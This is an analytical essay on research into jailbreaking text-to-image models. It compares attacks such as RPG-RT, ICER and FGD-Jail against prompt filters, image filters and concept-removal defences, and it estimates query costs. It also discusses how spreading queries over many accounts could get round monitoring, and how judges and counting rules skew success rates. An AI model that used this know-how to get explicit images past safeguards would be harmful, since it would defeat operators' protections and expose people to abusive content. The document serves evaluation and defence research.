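Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack beating a white-box one as a warning sign that a defence hides its gradients, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Against AdvUnlearn, a black-box attack scored about forty times as high as the white-box attack P4D. This shows that P4D made poor use of its access to the weights, though it doesn't prove that AdvUnlearn merely hides its gradients.

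The defence still had an effect. Cao and colleagues measured how closely each attack's pictures resembled those an unprotected model generated from the original prompts. Five of the earlier attacks scored between 0.47 and 0.54 against AdvUnlearn, and they note that even unrelated pictures score about 0.5. RPG-RT reached 0.64, but elsewhere they dismiss a similarity of about 0.65 as too low to be reasonable. AdvUnlearn may therefore protect better against someone who wants a particular scene than against someone who will accept any nude picture. ICER's 17.60%, under a rule that requires resemblance, is consistent with that.

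### What feedback adds

Cao's transfer test gives the clearest measure of how much feedback from the target helps an attacker, because it used one attack method throughout. Attackers trained on other systems got at most 6.46% of their images past Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, compared with 43.16% for the attacker trained on that filter. The filter was the same in both cases, so the failed transfers badly understated how vulnerable it was. They understated SLD-strong's vulnerability by less.

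ICER tests the same target with and without letting the attacker learn from earlier attempts. When Chin and colleagues gave the language model three fixed examples and one pass through the prompts, the attack succeeded against AdvUnlearn on 3.86% of them. Letting the attack replace those examples with its own successes, again in a single pass, raised the figure to 7.08%. The full run reached 17.60%, and continuing until new successes stopped appearing raised it to 27.25%.

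Learning from feedback therefore almost doubled the success rate for the same number of passes, and searching for longer then nearly quadrupled it. FLIRT also improved with a longer search, from 6.22% to 14.81%, so some of its earlier failure came from stopping too soon. A published success rate against AdvUnlearn evidently depends on how long the researchers ran the search.

An attack can also become worse when researchers adapt it. Chin's group modified P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and SneakyPrompt to account for the requirement that pictures resemble the original request. The changes didn't consistently help, and in some cases the attacks produced fewer unsafe pictures even before the resemblance check. In the tests of GuardT2I, the developers' own adaptive attack had full knowledge of the filter but did no better than some attacks that had none. Calling an attack "adaptive" means only that researchers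 tried to adapt it, so how much its failure shows about a defence depends on the effort they put in.

### What feedback costs

Cao and colleagues report that RPG-RT used 9,000 queries in training and needs none to adapt a new prompt. SneakyPrompt needs 50 queries for each new prompt, P4D 60 and FLIRT 1,000. RPG-RT therefore uses fewer queries in total than SneakyPrompt for more than 180 prompts, and fewer than FLIRT for more than 9.

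RPG-RT may need more than 9,000 queries to attack AdvUnlearn. The totals reported for the other attacks correspond to 30 prompts (SneakyPrompt's 1,500 queries, for instance, are 50 per prompt), but the main nudity test had 95. If RPG-RT's total also refers to 30 prompts, it needs 300 queries per prompt, and training on all 95 would take 28,500.

At a hypothetical price of five cents per picture, 9,000 queries would cost \$450 and 28,500 would cost \$1,425. Neither cost alone would deter a determined attacker. If needing this many queries protects a service, it is probably because they take time and attract attention.

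Attackers can avoid both problems by sending no trial queries. FGD-Jail, the zero-query attack that exploits differences between how filters and generators process a prompt, succeeded on average 29.2% or 33.3% of the time across six systems, depending on which of two detectors judged the images. A prompt counted as successful if any of its four images was unsafe. With one image per prompt, the averages fall to 23.56% and 26.00%. Li and colleagues built all six systems with a prompt filter as the only defence, so the averages don't show how well a zero-query attack would work against a removal method or an image filter.

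The attack succeeded with 22.22% of prompts on a single image when tested on one commercial service, GPT-image-2. Earlier attacks scored between 0% and 13.33% on the same test, so an operator who had tried only those would have thought the service's defences much stronger.

Public stand-ins can replace some of the missing feedback at no risk to the attacker. The average success rate with one image was 17.22% when Li and colleagues used only a classifier to stand in for the unknown filter, 23.00% when they used only a language-model filter, and 23.56% when they used both. Using both hardly raised the average above that of the language-model filter alone, but it made results more even across the two types of filter.

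SneakyPrompt, which can use feedback from its target, averaged only 7.6% in the same test by the same measure. Its prompts passed each filter at exactly the same rate whichever of the three generators the filter was paired with. That would be unlikely if the attack had searched against each complete system, so the researchers may have reused one set of prompts across generators. The low average therefore may not show that feedback is less useful than good stand-ins.

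Attackers can also use feedback from open models to search for prompts, then send a service only those that worked. Chin and colleagues collected 128 ICER prompts that had beaten four open defences, including AdvUnlearn, and reported success rates of 35.58% on DALL-E 3 and 41.35% on Midjourney. Prompts from six other attacks reached at most 16% and 23.27%. The ICER rates match whole numbers of successes out of 104 prompts, not 128. If the services refused the other 24, the rates over the full set would be about 29% and 34%, still well above the others.

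This considerably weakens the cost argument for hosted services. Getting feedback still took computing time, but the attacker got it from open models, where no operator could see the failed attempts.

### What a refusal tells the attacker

An attacker can learn much more from a picture than from a refusal. Even a harmless picture shows how much of the requested scene survived and how close the result came to being unsafe. A refusal usually shows only that some part of the system blocked the request, and the attacker may not know whether it was the prompt filter or the image filter.

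RPG-RT's ranking rules make the difference concrete. The attack learns from pairs of prompts in which one gave a better result than the other. Suppose the target answers a batch of trial prompts with $r$ refusals, $s$ safe pictures and $u$ unsafe pictures. If no two pictures have the same score, the number of usable pairs is

$$u(r+s)+\frac{s(s-1)}{2}+\frac{u(u-1)}{2}$$

RPG-RT learns from pairs of results in which one ranks above the other. Ten safe pictures give 45 pairs, because RPG-RT can rank them by how close each came to the attack's goal. Nine refusals and one unsafe picture give 9 pairs, each matching the unsafe picture with a refusal. Ten refusals give no pairs, because they can't be ranked against each other, so RPG-RT would have nothing to learn from.

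Cao's group acknowledges this weakness and says that training would stop if every attempt was refused. If every picture was safe, the attacker would have to get unsafe examples from elsewhere, because the model that scores pictures needs both kinds. Neither problem arose in the experiments, even on commercial services.

ICER has a similar difficulty. It succeeded with 84% of prompts on undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4, but with only 73.20% when Chin and colleagues switched on the built-in image filter. They attribute the drop to lost feedback, since ICER normally scores each picture on a continuous scale and can't do so when the filter withholds the picture.

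That is plausible, but other results from the same test cast doubt on it. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 90% to 57.20% and P4D's from 76% to 59.20%, although both search mainly with the model's internal calculations. FLIRT, which relies on the target's responses, went from 68% to 69.20%. An image filter lowers success by withholding unsafe pictures, even if the attacker learns no less as a result. To separate the two effects, researchers could let ICER see the withheld pictures during its search and keep the filter on for the final count. Any improvement over 73.20% would measure how much the missing feedback had reduced ICER's success rate.

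If refusals deprive an attacker of information, RPG-RT should gain less from training on filters than on defences that always return a picture. In Cao's nudity test, its lead over the best competing attack averages 21 percentage points on the six single filters and 26 on the eleven removal methods and aligned models. The difference fits this prediction, but it is weak evidence because the leads vary widely within each group, from 7 to 46 points on the filters alone.

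Removal methods such as AdvUnlearn have a disadvantage that a transfer test can't reveal. The model still produces a picture after every failed attempt, and an attacker can use those pictures to improve later attempts. A filter in front of the same model would block some attempts outright, and the attacker would learn less from the rest of the search.

### Rate limits, monitoring and retraining

Offline tests leave out everything an operator does in response to an attack. Chin and colleagues state explicitly that the defender in their test handles each request without knowing whether it is part of an attack, whereas a real operator can look at an account's whole history.

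A limit on requests mostly slows an attacker down. If a service allowed 100 pictures a day, for example, 9,000 queries would take 90 days on one account and nine days on ten. SneakyPrompt could finish a prompt in an afternoon under that limit, and a zero-query attack would hardly be affected.

Monitoring accounts could do more to limit attacks that need many queries. Suppose an operator closes an account after 20 refusals, and the service refuses a share $q$ of the account's requests. The account then lasts for about $20/q$ requests. If the service refuses half of an attacker's trial prompts, each account lasts for about 40 requests, and 9,000 queries would need about 225 accounts. Honest users would rarely lose their accounts. In OpenAI's test of 4o image generation, the service wrongly refused between 0.4% and 0.7% of everyday requests. At those rates, the account of someone refused only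 by mistake would last for roughly 2,900 to 5,000 requests.

The same rule would do much less against FGD-Jail. The filters in Li and colleagues' test refused about 38% of the attack's prompts on average, so an account would last for about 53 prompts. At the attack's average success rate of 23.56%, those would produce about 12 unsafe pictures. A service protected only by a removal method refuses no prompts, so counting refusals would catch nobody. The operator would have to look for long runs of similar prompts or inspect the pictures.

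These figures are illustrations, and direct evidence on monitoring is thin. Li and colleagues give exposure to monitoring as a reason to avoid queries, but they didn't measure it. The commercial tests weakly suggest that monitoring is less of an obstacle. Cao and colleagues trained RPG-RT on DALL-E 3 with ten prompts, which at 300 queries each would be about 3,000 requests, many of them plainly aimed at getting nudity. They finished, so whatever monitoring OpenAI had at the time didn't stop them soon enough. Monitoring may be stricter now, and an operator might treat a research account differently from a suspicious new one.

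There is better evidence that retraining can help, because AdvUnlearn is a form of retraining. Training on one kind of adversarial prompt also made the model more resistant to UnlearnDiffAtk, which wasn't used in the training. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded more than three times as often against ESD as against AdvUnlearn. An operator that trained on the attacks it observed could reasonably hope to stop some others too.

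RPG-RT and ICER show the limits of a single round of adversarial training. Both attacks write prompts in fairly ordinary language, while AdvUnlearn trained against small additions to the concept's name. Chin and colleagues suggest using ICER's prompts for further adversarial training, which might protect against some of these prompts. But an attacker could then train again on the updated model. Mindgard's researchers still got disturbing pictures from ChatGPT by making small changes to their prompts after OpenAI had added safeguards.

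Whether an operator can keep ahead of attackers depends on how many prompts or queries each side needs per round. If a defence can recover after observing a few hundred attack prompts, but an attacker needs thousands of new queries to break it again, even a defence that eventually fails could make sustained misuse impractical. Researchers could measure this by retraining RPG-RT and AdvUnlearn against each other for several rounds and recording how many queries RPG-RT needs each time to return to a 40% success rate.

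## How much of the difference comes from the way tests are run

An attack's success rate depends on how researchers count attempts, which prompts they use and how they judge the pictures. If those choices favour some defences over others, part of the uneven transfer comes from the tests.

### Counting images or prompts

Against AdvUnlearn, RPG-RT's success rate is about 21 times that of FLIRT, the next-best attack, when every image counts (40.35% versus 1.93%), but only about twice as high when one success in 30 images is enough (100% versus 47.37%).

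The rule can also change which defence looks stronger. The table gives Cao and colleagues' nudity results for two filters, first as a percentage of images and then as a percentage of prompts with at least one success in 30.

| Attack | Word list, images | Text-image filter, images | Word list, prompts | Text-image filter, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 19.86 | 14.91 | 35.79 | 89.47 |
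| P4D-K | 28.28 | 14.39 | 41.05 | 77.84 |
| SneakyPrompt | 29.30 | 14.39 | 50.53 | 84.21 |
| FLIRT | 34.56 | 14.91 | 84.21 | 78.95 |
| RPG-RT | 80.98 | 43.16 | 97.89 | 100.00 |

The word list is the weaker defence against all five attacks when success is counted per image, but the text-image filter is weaker against every attack except FLIRT when success is counted per prompt. Requesting 30 images for a prompt gives an attacker 30 chances to get past the text-image filter, but only one to get past the word list.

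The ranking of attacks also depends on whether success is counted by image or by prompt. Against SafeGen, FLIRT ranks sixth of seven by image, with 20.88%, but ties with RPG-RT for first by prompt, with 100%. FLIRT's prompt rates are also coarser than those of the other attacks because it handles the 95 prompts in groups of five. The rates match whole numbers of successes out of 19, so a single group changes the rate by more than five percentage points.

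### Nudity and violence

Against SLD-strong, Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 72.46% of images for nudity and 3.56% for violence. The two tests differed in much more than their subject. For violence, Cao and colleagues used 30 prompts written by GPT-4o instead of the 95 I2P prompts used for nudity, replaced NudeNet with Q16, gave SLD a different list of things to avoid, and ran Ring-A-Bell with different settings.

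Ring-A-Bell lost 95% of its success on the violence test, while the other six attacks lost between 19% and 76%. A harder test alone should have cut every attack's success by a similar share. Some of the drop is therefore probably specific to Ring-A-Bell, although its changed settings could be responsible.

The subject of the prompts also affects SLD-strong and GuardT2I differently. Moving from nudity to violence nearly halved SneakyPrompt's success against SLD-strong but more than tripled it against GuardT2I. RPG-RT's success also fell against SLD-strong and rose against GuardT2I. A lenient judge for violence would have raised the scores against both defences, so the judge alone can't have caused this. A study limited to nudity could easily rank the two defences in the wrong order for violence.

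### How automatic judges decide

NudeNet detects only exposed body parts. Q16 and MHSC both use CLIP's representation of the whole picture. Q16 classifies the picture as inappropriate or not, while MHSC has separate classifiers for several kinds of unsafe content.

*JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark by Jin, Weng and colleagues from the 2025 ICCV computer-vision conference, compared several of these judges with human labels. Annotators sorted pictures generated by ten models into 5,439 unsafe and 6,000 harmless ones. The first two columns below give the percentage of each group that a judge flagged.

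| Judge | Unsafe pictures flagged | Harmless pictures flagged | Reported rate if 30% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 40.95 | 6.35 | 16.7 |
| MHSC | 53.52 | 4.18 | 19.0 |
| LLaVA Guard | 44.92 | 4.06 | 16.3 |
| Azure moderation | 21.38 | 0.12 | 6.5 |
| OpenAI moderation | 3.99 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 86.43 | 2.90 | 28.0 |

The last column is a calculation for an imaginary set of pictures. If a share $p$ of them is unsafe, and a judge flags a share $t$ of unsafe pictures and $f$ of harmless ones, it reports a rate of

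$$m=t\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

When 30% of the pictures are unsafe, the reported rate ranges from 1.4% to 28.0%, depending only on the judge. The benchmark did not test NudeNet as a judge, so it provides no error rate for most of Cao and colleagues' results.

An imperfect judge doesn't necessarily exaggerate the differences between defences. If its error rates are the same on two systems whose true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the reported difference is

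$$m_1-m_2=(t-f)(p_1-p_2)$$

Q16's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate ($t-f$) is about 0.35, so a true difference of 30 percentage points between two systems would be measured as about 10. Q16 can show a difference where none exists only if its error rates vary between systems. This could happen if one defence makes unsafe pictures mild enough that Q16 fails to flag them.

False alarms inflate an attack's measured success rate more when a study counts a prompt as successful if any one of several images is flagged as unsafe. If false alarms are independent and occur at a rate $f$ per image, the chance of at least one in four harmless images is $1-(1-f)^4$, or about 23% for Q16 and 16% for MHSC. An attack that never produced anything unsafe could then appear to work on about a fifth of its prompts.

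### When the ranking changes with the judge

Li and colleagues scored six attacks on GPT-image-2 with two judges and two counting rules. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded.

| Attack | MHSC, one image | MHSC, four images | Q16, one image | Q16, four images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 0.00 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 13.33 |
| SneakyPrompt | 8.89 | 11.11 | 4.44 | 33.33 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.00 | 13.33 | 13.33 | 33.33 |
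| PGJ | 2.22 | 20.00 | 4.44 | 22.22 |
| U3-Attack | 0.00 | 17.78 | 4.44 | 35.56 |
| FGD-Jail | 22.22 | 26.67 | 22.22 | 40.00 |

FGD-Jail, the paper's own attack, comes first in every column, but the second-place attack differs in each: SneakyPrompt, PGJ, MMA-Diffusion and U3-Attack. Every rate is a multiple of 1/45, so the test probably used 45 prompts. If so, FGD-Jail leads by six prompts in the first column and by two in the last.

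Some of the four-image rates are no higher than false alarms alone might produce. But the service returned pictures for 93.33% of DACA's prompts, and MHSC counted only 2.22% of them as successes, so MHSC's false alarms must have been rarer here than in the benchmark, or concentrated on a few prompts.

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared four black-box attacks, including the paper's own, AdvPIE, that look for prompts that seem harmless but produce harmful images. Each attack revised 330 harmless starting prompts over 20 rounds, with three images per round. A prompt counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation service accepted it and a judge flagged at least one image. The judges were Google's SafeSearch and two vision-language models, Gemma and LLaVA Guard.

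Three trained annotators also judged 220 prompt-image pairs for each attack on each model. They counted a pair as a success when the prompt looked harmless and the picture was harmful. The table gives the results, as percentages, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with SafetyDPO training.

| Attack | Gemma | LLaVA Guard | SafeSearch | All three people | At least two | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
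| Groot | 11.55 | 9.35 | 0.11 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 21.0 |
| ART | 21.33 | 15.88 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 21.5 |
| FLIRT | 33.26 | 24.14 | 0.08 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 24.5 |
| AdvPIE | 30.45 | 24.73 | 0.11 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 34.0 |

The ranking of the attacks depends on who or what judges the pictures. FLIRT beats AdvPIE when Gemma is the judge, and the two are almost level under LLaVA Guard, but AdvPIE does nearly twice as well as FLIRT when judged by a majority of the annotators. Groot is last under Gemma but ties for first under SafeSearch. Groot's change in rank means little, because SafeSearch flags so few pictures. If all 6,600 revised prompts counted, SafeSearch success rates of 0.11% and 0.05% would be about seven and three successes.

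AdvPIE's success rate in human evaluation ranges from 1.5% to 34.0%, depending on how many annotators must agree, so an automatic judge has no single correct figure to match. Some of the gap between Gemma's 30.45% and the annotators' majority figure of 11.5% may also come from the prompts. In Jin and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's moderation service caught only 15.6% of prompts for shocking content, so it probably accepted some that the annotators considered harmful.

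Gemma also provided the feedback for AdvPIE's search, which should inflate AdvPIE's score when Gemma is the judge. Yet this is the only comparison on the four open models that AdvPIE lost outright. Ma and colleagues had changed FLIRT's scoring to match AdvPIE's, so FLIRT may have had the same advantage.

A stronger judge can agree with people much more closely. Jin and colleagues tested five attacks on seven image models with 400 prompts and used GPT-4o to score the results. People then verified the scores, which lowered the success rates by at most half a percentage point. The human rate was never higher than GPT-4o's, which suggests people rechecked only the pictures GPT-4o had flagged. If so, the test doesn't measure how many unsafe pictures GPT-4o missed.

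### Ten prompts with thirty images each

RPG-RT's 31.33% on DALL-E 3 represents 94 successes in 300 images, 30 from each of ten prompts. If those were 300 independent trials, the usual 95% confidence interval would be

$$0.3133\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3133\times0.6867}{300}}=0.3133\pm0.0525$$

or 26.1% to 36.6%.

Repeated tries of the same prompt aren't independent, because one prompt may work nearly every time and another almost never. Against the word list, SneakyPrompt succeeded on 29.30% of images. If those successes were independent, practically every prompt would have succeeded at least once in 30 tries, but only 50.53% did.

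A standard correction divides the number of images by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of images per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between images from the same prompt. The published results don't give $\rho$ for DALL-E 3. At $\rho=0.3$, the 300 images are worth about 31 independent ones. With 2.26 in place of 1.96, to allow for having only ten prompts, the interval becomes 12.5% to 50.2%. At the extreme, where each prompt always works or never does, there are only ten trials. Three successes in ten gives an interval of about 7% to 65%.

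The narrow interval is still useful for estimating how often these same ten prompts might succeed if someone ran them again on an unchanged service. Readers usually want to know what to expect from other prompts of the same kind, which the wider intervals describe.

Drawing more images from the same prompts hardly helps. At $\rho=0.3$, ten prompts with 300 images each would count as only about 33 independent images. The original 300 images would count as about 188 independent images if they came from 100 prompts with three images each.

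FLIRT's result of 0% on DALL-E 3 may be based on even less data. If it ran in groups of five prompts again, there were only two groups.

### Harmless requests and lost meaning

A filter can get a low attack success rate by refusing nearly everything, and Cao and colleagues don't report how often their filters refused harmless prompts. Jin and colleagues measured this with 10,000 harmless prompts from real users. They also tested 3,750 unsafe prompts that people had checked and 2,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts in two versions. The table gives the percentage of each group that a filter flagged, and its last column covers the original version of the MMA-Diffusion prompts.

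| Prompt filter | Unsafe | Harmless | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15.6 | 1.6 | 13.2 |
| Text classifier | 83.5 | 14.6 | 98.1 |
| DistilBERT classifier | 63.5 | 2.2 | 98.2 |
| OpenAI moderation | 43.8 | 0.1 | 70.7 |
| Google moderation | 75.9 | 9.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 13.8 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 54.8 | 99.1 |

GPT-4o caught the most unsafe prompts but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Giving it a few example decisions cut its false alarm rate to 28.7%, but it also missed slightly more unsafe prompts.

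Most requests to a real service are harmless, so even a moderate error rate means refusing many of them. Suppose ten of every 1,000 requests are unsafe. The text classifier would stop about eight of them and refuse about 145 harmless requests. OpenAI's moderation service would stop only about four but refuse just one or two harmless requests. The text classifier would look much better in an attack test, but an operator might still reasonably choose the moderation service.

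People can also disagree about which prompts are harmless. When people relabelled I2P for the benchmark, they classed 36.3% of its prompts as safe or irrelevant and 2.6% as sexual, compared with 17.7% labelled sexual originally. The original labels could still be right, because a prompt that looks innocent can produce an inappropriate picture, but the disagreement makes a prompt filter's failures on I2P harder to interpret. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 6.00% of the prompts in Wang and colleagues' test, which may be partly because some of them contained text that few people would have blocked.

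Attack success rates can also include pictures that don't show what the attacker asked for. Jin and colleagues define a successful attack as one whose picture matches the original request, but they report the match separately from the success rate. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DACA succeeded on 8.25% of prompts and MMA-Diffusion on 4.75%, but only 30.00% of DACA's pictures matched the request, compared with 58.42% of MMA-Diffusion's. If those shares also hold for the successful pictures, DACA's rate falls to about 2.5% and MMA-Diffusion's to about 2.8%.

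RPG-RT's best score against the text-image filter, 77.72%, has the same problem. Its pictures at that setting had an average similarity of 0.66 to the originals, about the level that Cao and colleagues dismiss as too low.

### Researchers who test their own attacks

RPG-RT and FGD-Jail did best overall in their own developers' tests, and AdvPIE came first or tied for first in eleven of twelve comparisons on open models. New attacks may be better than old ones, but researchers also know their own method best, choose the tests, and have little reason to publish an attack that performs worse than existing ones.

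Jin and colleagues tested five existing attacks, none of them their own, against GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter and MHSC as the image filter. No attack succeeded on more than 8.25% of prompts on any model. Ring-A-Bell never exceeded 0.75%, which supports the earlier finding that it does badly against filters that check the text.

In their results for SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, the share of prompts that passed both filters equals the success rate on all seven models. This is odd, because it would mean GPT-4o rated every picture that got through as unsafe. The researchers may have counted passes differently for these attacks.

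Researchers' bias towards their own attacks mainly affects claims about which attack is best. Researchers have much less reason to make someone else's attack succeed against one defence and fail against another.

### Differences too large to blame on the tests

Some of the unevenness could easily come from measurement. The interval at $\rho=0.3$ includes both RPG-RT's 31.33% on DALL-E 3 and its 13.89% against three layers on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The order of the older attacks on GPT-image-2 depends on the judge and the counting rule. RPG-RT's advantage against AdvUnlearn is probably real, but its size depends heavily on whether successes are counted by image or by prompt.

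Errors by NudeNet could not have produced Ring-A-Bell's difference between the word list and SLD-strong, because the word list blocked nearly all the prompts before there was any image to judge. The difference is larger by prompts (1.05% and 100%) than by images (0.74% and 72.46%).

MMA-Diffusion's prompts also passed two prompt filters at very different rates, again without an image judge. In Jin and colleagues' test, the word list accepted 86.8% of them and the DistilBERT classifier accepted 1.8%. Li and colleagues tested different prompts on what appears to be the same classifier, and 2.67% passed. Strictness doesn't fully explain the difference between the filters, since they flagged similar shares of harmless prompts (1.6% and 2.2%).

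The failed transfers to Stable Diffusion's built-in filter are also hard to attribute to detector error. The attacker trained on SLD-strong got 4.00% of its images past that filter, compared with 43.16% for the attacker trained on the filter itself, as counted by the same detector. False alarms would have raised the lower figure too, so the detector could have created the gap only by missing nearly all of the first attacker's unsafe images while catching the second's.
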